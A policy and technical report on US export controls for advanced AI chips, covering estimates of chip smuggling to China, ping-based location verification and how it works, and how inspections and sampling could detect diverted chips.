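# Location Verification for Exported AI Chips and Its Possible Use in Domestic Compute Oversight

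## Export controls on AI chips and how chips reach China

Location verification is any method of checking that a computer chip is where it is supposed to be. In 2025, members of the US Congress proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require the most advanced AI chips to have location verification when companies sell them abroad. They wanted to detect chips smuggled to China in violation of US export law.

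An AI chip is a data-center processor that companies use to train or run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100 and H200, from its Hopper generation, and the B200, from the newer Blackwell generation. Engineers often call them GPUs, or graphics processing units, because they descend from video cards. One B200 has about as much computing power as two H100s, so analysts often count in H100-equivalents rather than individual chips. The usual method, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* follows, divides a chip's peak operations per second at 8-bit precision by the H100's.

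### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers and enforces US export controls. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the restrictions a year later. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the restrictions are meant to make it harder for companies based in China to obtain the computing power that frontier AI models need, for both military and civilian uses.

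The United States has since tightened and loosened its rules more than once. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules and sold it widely in China. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling by the research group Epoch AI, the Commerce Department began to require licenses for the H20 too in April 2025 and relented in July, after which China restricted imports of the chip. The Biden administration had also issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the scheme, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

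US export controls cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers of chips. An export sends a chip out of the United States, as when an American firm ships a server to Malaysia. A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Shenzhen. An in-country transfer changes the chip's user or use within a single foreign country, as when the buyer sells the server to a neighbor in Kuala Lumpur. The controls also cover chips that never enter the United States, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Without this rule, the controls would miss most of the trade, since the factories that make Nvidia's chips are largely in Taiwan.

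Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. It does not have to involve China directly. A chip can leave the United States lawfully, reach its approved buyer, and be diverted a year later when that buyer sells it to an unauthorized user.

### What China may buy

Some advanced chips can now be exported to China legally. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. BIS put the decision into a rule on January 13, 2026. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) explains that the rule replaced a presumption of denial for the H200 and comparable chips with case-by-case review. An applicant must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders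 or take factory capacity from American buyers, and that total shipments to China will not exceed 50 percent of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. The seller must also identify downstream and remote users. Each chip passes through a testing laboratory in the United States on its way from Taiwan to China, which allows the government to collect a 25 percent tariff. Blackwell chips still cannot be sold to China.

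US approval has led to fewer chip sales to China than one might expect. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s. In July 2026 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that exports so far had been "minimal," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing's restrictions were part of the reason. China also approves imports of the chips case by case, and James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each Chinese company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Sales of licensed Hopper products to China reached $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter, but the company then stopped shipping them, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)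 reported on November 18. Nvidia made that choice itself, and the licensing policy did not change.

The rules for other countries tightened in the same week. In a rule in force since November 19, 2026, BIS restored license requirements for three groups of countries of concern and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries, subject to reporting. The rule also addresses remote access, in which customers rent computing time on chips that stay in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 H100s.

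### From designer to end user

A chip may pass through three or four owners between Nvidia and the company that uses it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the main sales routes. Some large customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo or HPE, which assemble chips into finished machines. Much of the rest goes through a few big distributors, including TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which seldom sell to end users and instead supply a diffuse, worldwide network of small resellers.

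Nvidia and the server builders are liable for their own sales to prohibited customers, but they are liable for a distributor's or reseller's later sales only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. Under BIS guidance, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding information. Resellers, including foreign ones, are also liable because the controls still apply after the chips are sold. Foreign resellers can be hard to bring to court, however. BIS can act on its own to impose civil penalties on a foreign firm, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition. Enforcement mostly stops inside China because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the United States controls.

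Diversion tends to happen after a sale that looked legitimate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes two main routes. In one, smugglers set up shell companies in third countries, buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and reexport them, sometimes labeled as goods such as tea or toys. In the other, they set up a real cloud-computing company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or Nvidia itself, install some of the machines and send the rest to China. The second route is harder to spot because the customer has a real data center and a real business.

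Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is suspected of smuggling chips to China, but the evidence is ambiguous. Journalists found that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, while Nvidia's check of Megaspeed's sites accounted for about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, giving them remote access.

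Chinese government records show that Chinese universities are also buyers, according to Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026). Southeast Asia is a recurring transshipment point. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of diversion. On December 3, 2026, he conceded before a Senate committee that smuggling had probably occurred, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

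### How many chips

In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds or perhaps low thousands of controlled chips into China that year, and warned that far larger operations were feasible. Industry sources told Gregory Allen, an analyst who testified to the House science committee, that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

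*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites a widely circulated estimate that over 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates come from statistical models that extrapolate from known cases, not from direct counts. CNAS built the first such model, for 2024 alone. It simulated the two smuggling routes many thousands of times, each time randomly choosing plausible values for inputs such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. The median result was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later used that result as the starting point for a 2025 estimate.

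Epoch AI's model, the most detailed, estimates the amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. The first estimates diversion from the legal trade by taking the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounting them for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaling the result up for undetected cases. The second estimates resale inside China by multiplying the number of vendors (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adding an allowance for buyers who bypass the vendors. The two estimates should agree, because every smuggled chip must leave the legal trade and then reach a buyer. They roughly do, with medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. A weighted blend gives 660,000, which would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

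Epoch AI also set the three models side by side, with 90 percent ranges:

| Model | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| Zakaria, for ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

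CSET's figure of "over 450,000" is close to both Epoch AI's count of physical chips and Zakaria's total in H100-equivalents. It more likely matches Epoch AI's count, because CSET refers to chips.

The ranges deserve more attention than the medians. Most of their width comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. If the 282,000 H100-equivalents of known diversion are taken at face value, the total would be about 350,000 at 80 percent detection and 2.8 million at 10 percent. Nearly nine-tenths of the known diversion comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the $2.5 billion in servers that prosecutors say people affiliated with Super Micro diverted. Neither amount is proven, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing.

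The rough agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria's estimate and the resale half of Epoch AI's both draw on CNAS. Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling on this scale would produce such a gap, though the gap doesn't prove that smuggling occurred. It seems safe to say that the trade involved hundreds of thousands of chips over the two years, but the evidence can't establish whether the total was 200,000 or a million.

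These figures all exclude remote access, which doesn't require moving chips into China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

### What BIS has to work with

BIS finds diversion by combining trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. In 2021 it made only about 1,000 such visits worldwide, for every kind of controlled good, and about a tenth of those took place before a license was granted. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments of chips.

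A more basic gap is in record-keeping. CNAS observed in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be, and proposed a registry that would record individual chips with their owners and locations. Three years later, Avellar and Grunewald describe much the same problem. License applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over time, but no rule requires an inventory of what most buyers have on site now. An inspector who visits a data center may therefore have no reliable list of the chips that should be there.

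The bureau has also been short of money, though less so lately. Its budget was $191 million when CNAS wrote in June 2025, and only part of that paid for enforcement. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in just three reported cases had probably made more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year. Congress then approved a 23 percent increase for fiscal 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. For fiscal 2027 the administration has requested $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill provides $414.2 million, according to the summary in the committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the full request would be enough, given the bureau's outdated technology. They favor methods that put most of the work on private companies, which is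 partly why location verification appeals to them.

### Two camps and two questions

Supporters of such checks have different goals. China hawks, the policymakers and advocates who prioritize denying China advanced technology, objected to the H200 sales because they wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, makes the hawks' case for location checks on the grounds that China is pursuing leadership in AI, smuggling is documented, and existing enforcement has not stopped it.

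For AI safety advocates, whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, whoever builds it, knowing where chips are has uses beyond keeping them from China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that location verification features "could unlock new governance mechanisms for regulators." Avellar and Grunewald regard export enforcement as a chance to test methods that could later monitor international agreements on AI.

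This kind of alliance raises two questions. The first is whether systems built to enforce export controls could later support domestic compute oversight, meaning government rules that require reporting, inspection or limits on large-scale AI computing inside the United States. The second is whether China hawks support these systems only while they are used abroad. If so, trying to use them domestically could end the support that got them built.

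## How a chip's location can be checked by timing a signal

Since 2024, the best-known proposals for verifying the location of exported AI chips have relied on ping-based location verification, which times a signal between a chip and a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is near the server. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because many things besides distance can delay a signal.

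### Verifying, tracking and disabling

Location verification tests an existing claim about where a chip is, such as that it is in a particular data center in Malaysia. Headlines often call this "tracking," but tracking means recording where something goes. Brass and Aarne, who worked out the timing method for AI chips in a 2024 report for IAPS, wanted owners to be able to "make verifiable claims about the approximate location of their chips." Repeated checks come closer to tracking. If a chip's replies suddenly slow down, it may have moved, and with enough servers an operator could estimate where a chip is without any claim to test. Brass and Aarne list both among the possible uses.

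Geofencing goes further than checking a chip's location, because a geofenced chip works only in certain places. The chip has to act on the result of a location check, so it may need a reliable clock to measure how long ago it last passed one. A chip that only answers pings doesn't need such a clock, because the server can do the timing. Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, lets someone else turn a chip off wherever it is. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defense of the bill, stresses that a chip with ping-based software would keep working normally even after someone moved it.

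Engineers could combine these functions. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators might one day slow or shut down chips that fail a check. A later IAPS design document would allow this only after the checks had been thoroughly tested, and says it might require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

### The exchange between server and chip

The timing technique is older than the controls on AI chips. Network researchers developed it to locate computers on the Internet, and others adapted it to check whether cloud companies keep customers' data in the country they promised. Companies already use pings for that purpose, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. In January 2024, a CNAS report co-written by Aarne outlined a speed-of-light check for AI chips, and Brass and Aarne published a fuller proposal in April. That July, the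 research agenda *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed verifying chip locations as an unsolved problem.

The method requires a chip to prove which chip it is, which engineers call attestation. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* explains that the manufacturer builds a unique pair of cryptographic keys into a device and issues a certificate to authenticate them. The device signs statements with the secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature was made with that secret key. Recent AI chips already have such keys because some cloud customers want proof that the machines handling their confidential data are genuine. Intel, for example, runs a verification service that forwards evidence from Nvidia GPUs to Nvidia's attestation service.

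A ping-based check adds timing to this process. A landmark server, a trusted server at a known location, generates a random number, records the time and sends the number to the chip. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and returns the signature. The server records when the signature arrives and checks that it is valid. The signature identifies the chip, and the difference between the two recorded times is the round-trip time.

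The signature and the random number prevent cheating. Without the signature, any computer near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. If the random number were not fresh, a smuggler could have a chip in Shenzhen sign the expected message in advance and leave the signature on a computer in Singapore, which would reply very quickly. Ordinary attestation also uses a fresh random number. In NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example*, the company's tool generates a new one before collecting evidence from a machine with eight GPUs.

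Most AI chips can't run this exchange alone, because they are specialized for calculation and depend on an ordinary processor (CPU) to communicate with the network. In the IAPS design, the CPU passes the messages along, but the AI chip signs them. The system has to prevent the CPU from copying the chip's key or using it from a distance. Otherwise, the timing would measure the distance to the CPU, and the chip could be anywhere. The chip's owner also has to open a path through the data center's firewall, which would normally block pings from outside.

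A burst of traffic can delay any single ping, so the IAPS design has each landmark send about 20 pings and keep only the fastest reply. Congestion can only add time to a trip, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on how far the chip can be from the landmark.

The chip could also start the exchange. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes secure hardware for future AI chips, describes a device that contacts a landmark, possibly without identifying itself, and measures the delay. The device could then certify only that it is in an allowed area. This would reveal less about the owner, but a regulator would have to trust the device's clock and calculations as well as its key.

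### From time to distance

The server turns the time into a maximum distance with one formula:

distance ≤ speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The chip's maximum distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time, because the signal travels out and back. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time adds up to 150 km to the possible distance. In ordinary optical fiber, light moves at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the figure to 100 km. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) used the fiber figure to locate a rented Nvidia B200. The nearest measuring point recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which put the machine within 79 km of that point.

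No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a chip that passes a test based on that speed is within the limit, provided that its key is secure and the landmark is honest. Using the slower speed of light in fiber gives a smaller circle, but a smuggler with a fast enough radio or laser link could in principle reply from outside it. Honest chips can fail the stricter vacuum-speed test because their replies still travel through fiber, with detours and switching delays on the way. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought this might happen more than half the time.

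The result of their example depends on whether the signal is assumed to travel at fiber speed or vacuum speed. In the example, a round trip between a chip in Tokyo and a landmark in Osaka takes 9.33 milliseconds. At fiber speed, the chip must be within 933 km of Osaka, and they concluded that it could not plausibly be in China. At vacuum speed, the limit grows to about 1,400 km, which includes part of northeastern China. A landmark in Tokyo would solve this problem. In the second half of the example, the Japanese buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai. The round trip to Osaka then takes about 48 milliseconds, and the fiber-speed limit grows to 4,848 km, so China is no longer excluded.

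Each landmark gives a circle that the chip must be inside, so using several landmarks narrows the location to the area where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes statistical methods, which use past measurements to estimate where a chip most likely is. In the IAPS design, landmarks first ping each other across known distances, and a curve fitted to the results gives a maximum distance for each delay. About 95 percent of the observations fall below the curve. This produces tighter estimates than the speed of light does, but they can be wrong when a route is unusually fast. An operator can often show that a chip is outside China using the speed-of-light limit alone.

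### An easy case and a hard one

Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and that there is a landmark in Singapore. The nearest part of mainland China is roughly 2,000 km away. Dividing 2,000 by 150 gives 13.3, so a valid reply in under about 13 milliseconds rules China out, even if the smuggler has the fastest link that physics permits. A chip that is actually in Johor should easily reply in time, because a signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 30 km and back through fiber, which leaves more than 12 milliseconds for detours, switching and signing.

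A reply in 5 milliseconds would put the chip within 750 km of Singapore. The chip could still be in Indonesia, so the check would confirm the region but not the country. A reply in 60 milliseconds would prove almost nothing, because the chip could be up to 9,000 km away at vacuum speed or 6,000 km away at fiber speed. Both Johor and nearly all of China are within either distance.

Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is much harder, since the city is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works through a similar problem for Seoul, which is close to North Korea and across the Yellow Sea from China. The table gives the longest round-trip time that would still rule out the restricted territory.

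| Landmark | Territory to rule out | Distance | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fiber speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | China | 2,000 km | 13.3 ms | 20 ms |
| Seoul | China | 390 km | 2.6 ms | 3.9 ms |
| Hanoi | China | 140 km | 0.9 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Seoul | North Korea | 38 km | 0.25 ms | 0.38 ms |

At these distances, the time a chip takes to sign the random number matters. The post assumes that signing probably takes less than a millisecond, but this is a guess. If signing takes half a millisecond, a chip in Hanoi has only about 0.4 milliseconds left for travel under the vacuum limit, enough for about 40 km of perfectly straight fiber with no time left for switches. If signing takes a full millisecond, the chip fails the check even in the same room as the landmark.

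An operator could subtract signing time from the result, but only the shortest time in which anyone could produce the signature. If the operator subtracted a full millisecond and a smuggler found a way to sign in half that time, the smuggler could use the spare half-millisecond to hide up to 75 km of distance, more than half of Hanoi's margin. The LessWrong post proposes also sending an ordinary ping, which requires no signature, and subtracting its time from that of the signed reply. The difference should be the signing time, and a longer difference than normal suggests that the chip is somewhere behind the address that answered the ordinary ping. The owner could defeat this check by slowing the ordinary pings, as the post acknowledges, although a comparison with other computers nearby might reveal the delay.

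The more direct solution is to put landmarks very close to the chips. Brass and Aarne thought a few would be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from the restricted countries, while parts of Asia and Eastern Europe would need one for each major city or subregion. They estimated that several dozen would cover the world for anti-smuggling purposes. A later IAPS estimate was 100 to 500, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Ordinary servers can serve as landmarks, and a demonstration on H100s used Google's cloud servers.

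### What a slow reply means

A reply can be slow for many innocent reasons. Internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between networks and often takes a roundabout route. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to New York that might pass through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki before crossing the Atlantic, covering 11,050 km instead of 7,500. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so if the signal is assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a reply that takes longer than about 133 milliseconds doesn't rule out any location.

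The owner can also add delay on purpose. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen may produce the same measurement as a legitimately held chip in Johor with a bad connection. Alpay and Alpay therefore call round-trip time "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away, much less that it has been diverted.

A fast reply to a server far from a chip's declared location would show that the chip is somewhere else. If a chip declared in Malaysia answered a server in Hong Kong within a millisecond, it would have to be within 150 km of Hong Kong. But a smuggler has no reason to allow that reply, and can delay or block it.

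A missing response is equally ambiguous, because a chip can't respond while it is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method works only after a data center has installed the chips and connected them to a network. Before then, a chip that disappears between the port and the data center looks the same as one waiting in a warehouse.

For these reasons, a workable rule would require the owner to produce a fast reply. Brass and Aarne propose a fixed time limit for each landmark. If the chip's reply is late, the regulator can't rule out that the chip is in a restricted country and investigates further. The IAPS design would repeat the measurements over hours or days and flag a chip only if the suspicious pattern persisted. Analysts could then examine the network route or ask the Internet provider about it. Proof of diversion would have to come from this kind of follow-up or from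 a site inspection.

### Satellites and network addresses

GPS is an alternative to timing and is accurate to within a few meters in good conditions, but its signals are weak. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, they often can't get through the walls of a data center. The bigger problem is that anyone who controls the building can feed a GPS receiver false signals, because the receiver works out its own position from the signals it picks up and then reports the answer. Civilian GPS signals are unencrypted, and researchers have built a device for faking them for about $200. Some newer satellite signals, including those of Europe's Galileo system, carry a form of authentication. The IAPS design would use these to supplement timing near borders, where timing is least reliable, but owners would have to install antennas.

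Network-based location, which specialists call topology-based, estimates where a device is from its network surroundings, such as an Internet address that belongs to a provider in a certain city, or the cell towers or Wi-Fi routers within range. This can be accurate to between 50 and 500 meters in a city, but it is easy to fake. Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, note that a virtual private network (VPN) or a proxy can disguise where an Internet address is, because both pass traffic through a computer somewhere else. Using cell towers or Wi-Fi would usually require an antenna on the chip, where space is scarce.

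A VPN helps a smuggler much less against a timing check, because the detour slows the reply and so enlarges the area in which the chip might be. The timing method is much less precise than either alternative but harder to fool, and precision of tens or hundreds of kilometers is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen. Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote a CSET report on location verification with two colleagues, told Tavenner that they had looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judged that only ping-based checks and physical inspections met all four criteria.

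How precisely a timing check locates a chip, and therefore how much it reveals about the owner, depends heavily on where the operator places the landmark servers. CAIS Action Fund puts the precision at about 50 miles, which at fiber speed corresponds to a reply in 0.8 milliseconds. A more distant landmark would reveal less, and one in the same building could locate a chip very closely.

### Why "on-chip" is misleading

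In the ping-based method, the chip only signs a number. Landmark servers measure the delay, and software outside the chip calculates the distance. The chip keeps no record of where it is, and manufacturers don't have to add a tracking component to the silicon, although people often describe location verification as an "on-chip" mechanism.

The secret key has to be inside the chip, and it already is. James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip's die, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Nvidia would need to update the firmware, the built-in software that operates the chip, so that the chip could answer landmarks. Someone would also have to set up and protect the landmarks. A July 2025 draft of the bill, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act*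 (2025), describes the method as verification through a landmark server using "secure software or firmware enabled mechanisms." The location software Nvidia has developed for its customers also measures delays to outside servers, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

The method relies on existing parts, so companies could add it to chips they have already designed, but it also has those parts' weaknesses. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. A copied key would let another machine answer from the approved location. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, concedes that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof mechanisms designed into the hardware, but says those mechanisms would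 probably take significant further research and development.

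## How much smuggling location checks would catch, and at what cost

Smugglers will probably find ways around any location check. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can still be effective if it makes evasion more expensive. Jacob Feldgoise, co-author of CSET's October 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, told Tavenner that no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely, and that the aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. He thought location checks would help by giving BIS leads to investigate and by forcing smugglers to spend money evading the checks. That expense could deter some smuggling, but he thought it was impossible to know exactly how much.

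### Sorting chips by suspicion

Tim Fist, a policy analyst at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS "has no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips are overseas. A location check would let the bureau separate chips that are very likely still in legitimate hands from those that are worth investigating.

A hypothetical example shows how much location checks could help investigators. Suppose a million AI chips are abroad and smugglers have diverted 100,000 of them. An investigator who picked chips at random would find a diverted one 10 percent of the time. Now suppose every chip has to pass a ping-based check, and all the diverted chips fail, as do 5 percent of the others because of bad connections. BIS would then have a list of 145,000 suspicious chips, and 69 percent of them would be diverted.

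The list would still be useful if smugglers could get half of their chips through the check. It would shrink to 95,000 chips, 53 percent of them diverted, so an investigator checking it would find diverted chips about five times as often as one picking chips at random. The check would miss the other 50,000 diverted chips.

A failed check is weaker evidence of smuggling when smuggling is rare. If only 10,000 of the million chips were diverted and all of them failed, failures among legitimately held chips would still outnumber them almost five to one. The check's usefulness therefore depends heavily on how often legitimately held chips fail, which depends on how close the landmark servers are. Chips in the same data center share a network connection, so false alarms would tend to come in clusters, and one inquiry might clear thousands of chips.

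Location checks could also narrow estimates of how much smuggling occurs, since the main uncertainty is how much goes undetected. If every covered chip had to respond to checks, BIS could count those that didn't. The count would include broken and idle chips and miss any that had falsely passed, but it wouldn't depend on which cases prosecutors and reporters happened to uncover.

### CSET's four criteria

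CSET's four criteria are roughly that a location check be verifiable (someone other than the owner can confirm the result), accurate (the result is precise enough to be useful), secure (the owner can't easily fake it) and repeatable (the regulator can run the check again later). Repeatability matters because a chip that is in the right place in January may be gone by June.

The researchers considered physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by GPS, network or ping. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met the security criterion, and some of the other methods also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria.

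Avellar and Grunewald separately rated the effectiveness of methods that could be ready in about a year. The two assessments mostly agree:

| Method | What happens | CSET's finding | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits the data center | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Ping-based check | A server times the chip's signed reply | Meets all four criteria | High |
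| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Falls short on security | High, if the requests are random and urgent |
| Video inspection | An inspector watches through cameras | Falls short on security | Medium |
| Inventory software | Software lists the chips in use | Falls short on security | Not rated |
| GPS or network-based location | A device estimates its position from outside signals | Falls short on security | Not rated |

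Avellar and Grunewald also considered paperwork checks, in which an auditor traces a sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. They gave these checks a low rating because smugglers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

### Why a small sample can be enough

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. If a tenth of a large shipment is missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 90 percent chance of being present. The chance that 30 such chips are all present is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4 percent, so checking 30 chips will reveal at least one missing chip about 96 percent of the time. The general formula is:

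chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)ⁿ

Here n is the number of chips checked. Small losses take many more checks to find:

| Share of chips missing | Chance that 30 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 5 |

Thirty checks work about as well for a shipment of 100,000 chips as for one of 1,000, so sampling is well suited to large cloud companies that install some of their machines and divert the rest. It helps less with small shell companies. A shell company that reexports everything it buys would fail on the first chip, but the inspector would still have to reach every such company.

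The calculation assumes that the inspector, not the owner, chooses which chips to check, and that the inspector always notices when one is missing. Suppose the owner replaces each missing chip with a replica, and the inspector recognizes only one replica in five. If a tenth of the chips are missing, each check has a 2 percent chance of revealing a missing chip instead of 10 percent. The chance that 30 checks reveal at least one falls from 96 percent to 45 percent.

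### Replicas and the Super Micro case

Prosecutors say smugglers have already tried using replicas. In March 2026 they charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of US AI technology. The men allegedly sent servers with Nvidia chips to a company in Southeast Asia and on to customers in China. According to the indictment, they tried to fool auditors by doctoring paperwork and putting out dummy servers, using a hair dryer to apply the serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald add that the dummies were non-working replicas with manufacturer labels, and that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

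One of the three, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun's plea means the case rests on more than suspicion, but the total amount diverted is still an allegation.

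The case exposes a weakness in the usual inspection routine. In the version Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company first submits its export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of its racks and its shipping records. Inspectors then compare a random sample of serial numbers with the list and take photographs that record the time and place. A good replica with the right sticker could pass each of these steps, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors also confirm that the equipment works, check the labels for tampering and verify the identity of everyone who represents the company.

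A stronger test, called attestation, is to turn on a chip and have it sign a challenge with its secret key, which a replica would lack. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen many chips and attestation to confirm a few, since attestation takes more time. Physical inspections would then rely on the same keys as ping-based checks, so both would be vulnerable if someone copied a key.

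A ping-based check would probably have hampered the scheme that prosecutors describe. The dummy servers couldn't have signed anything, and the real ones, answering from China, would have responded too slowly to pass. Even an imperfect check can make smuggling harder, because the smugglers would have needed to defeat the landmark servers' checks as well as deceive the auditors.

Advance notice also makes deception easier. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that the bill refers only to "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random or at short notice, so companies could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. They could also use the time to bring in replicas. Unannounced visits would make both harder, but the host country and the data center would have to let inspectors in without warning.

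Inspectors also need inventory lists, which BIS often lacks. Data centers with a special approval called Validated End User status already have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending such requirements to others. Even a rough idea of how many chips a site has can help, because a building too small for the chips its owner claims to have there is reason enough to investigate.

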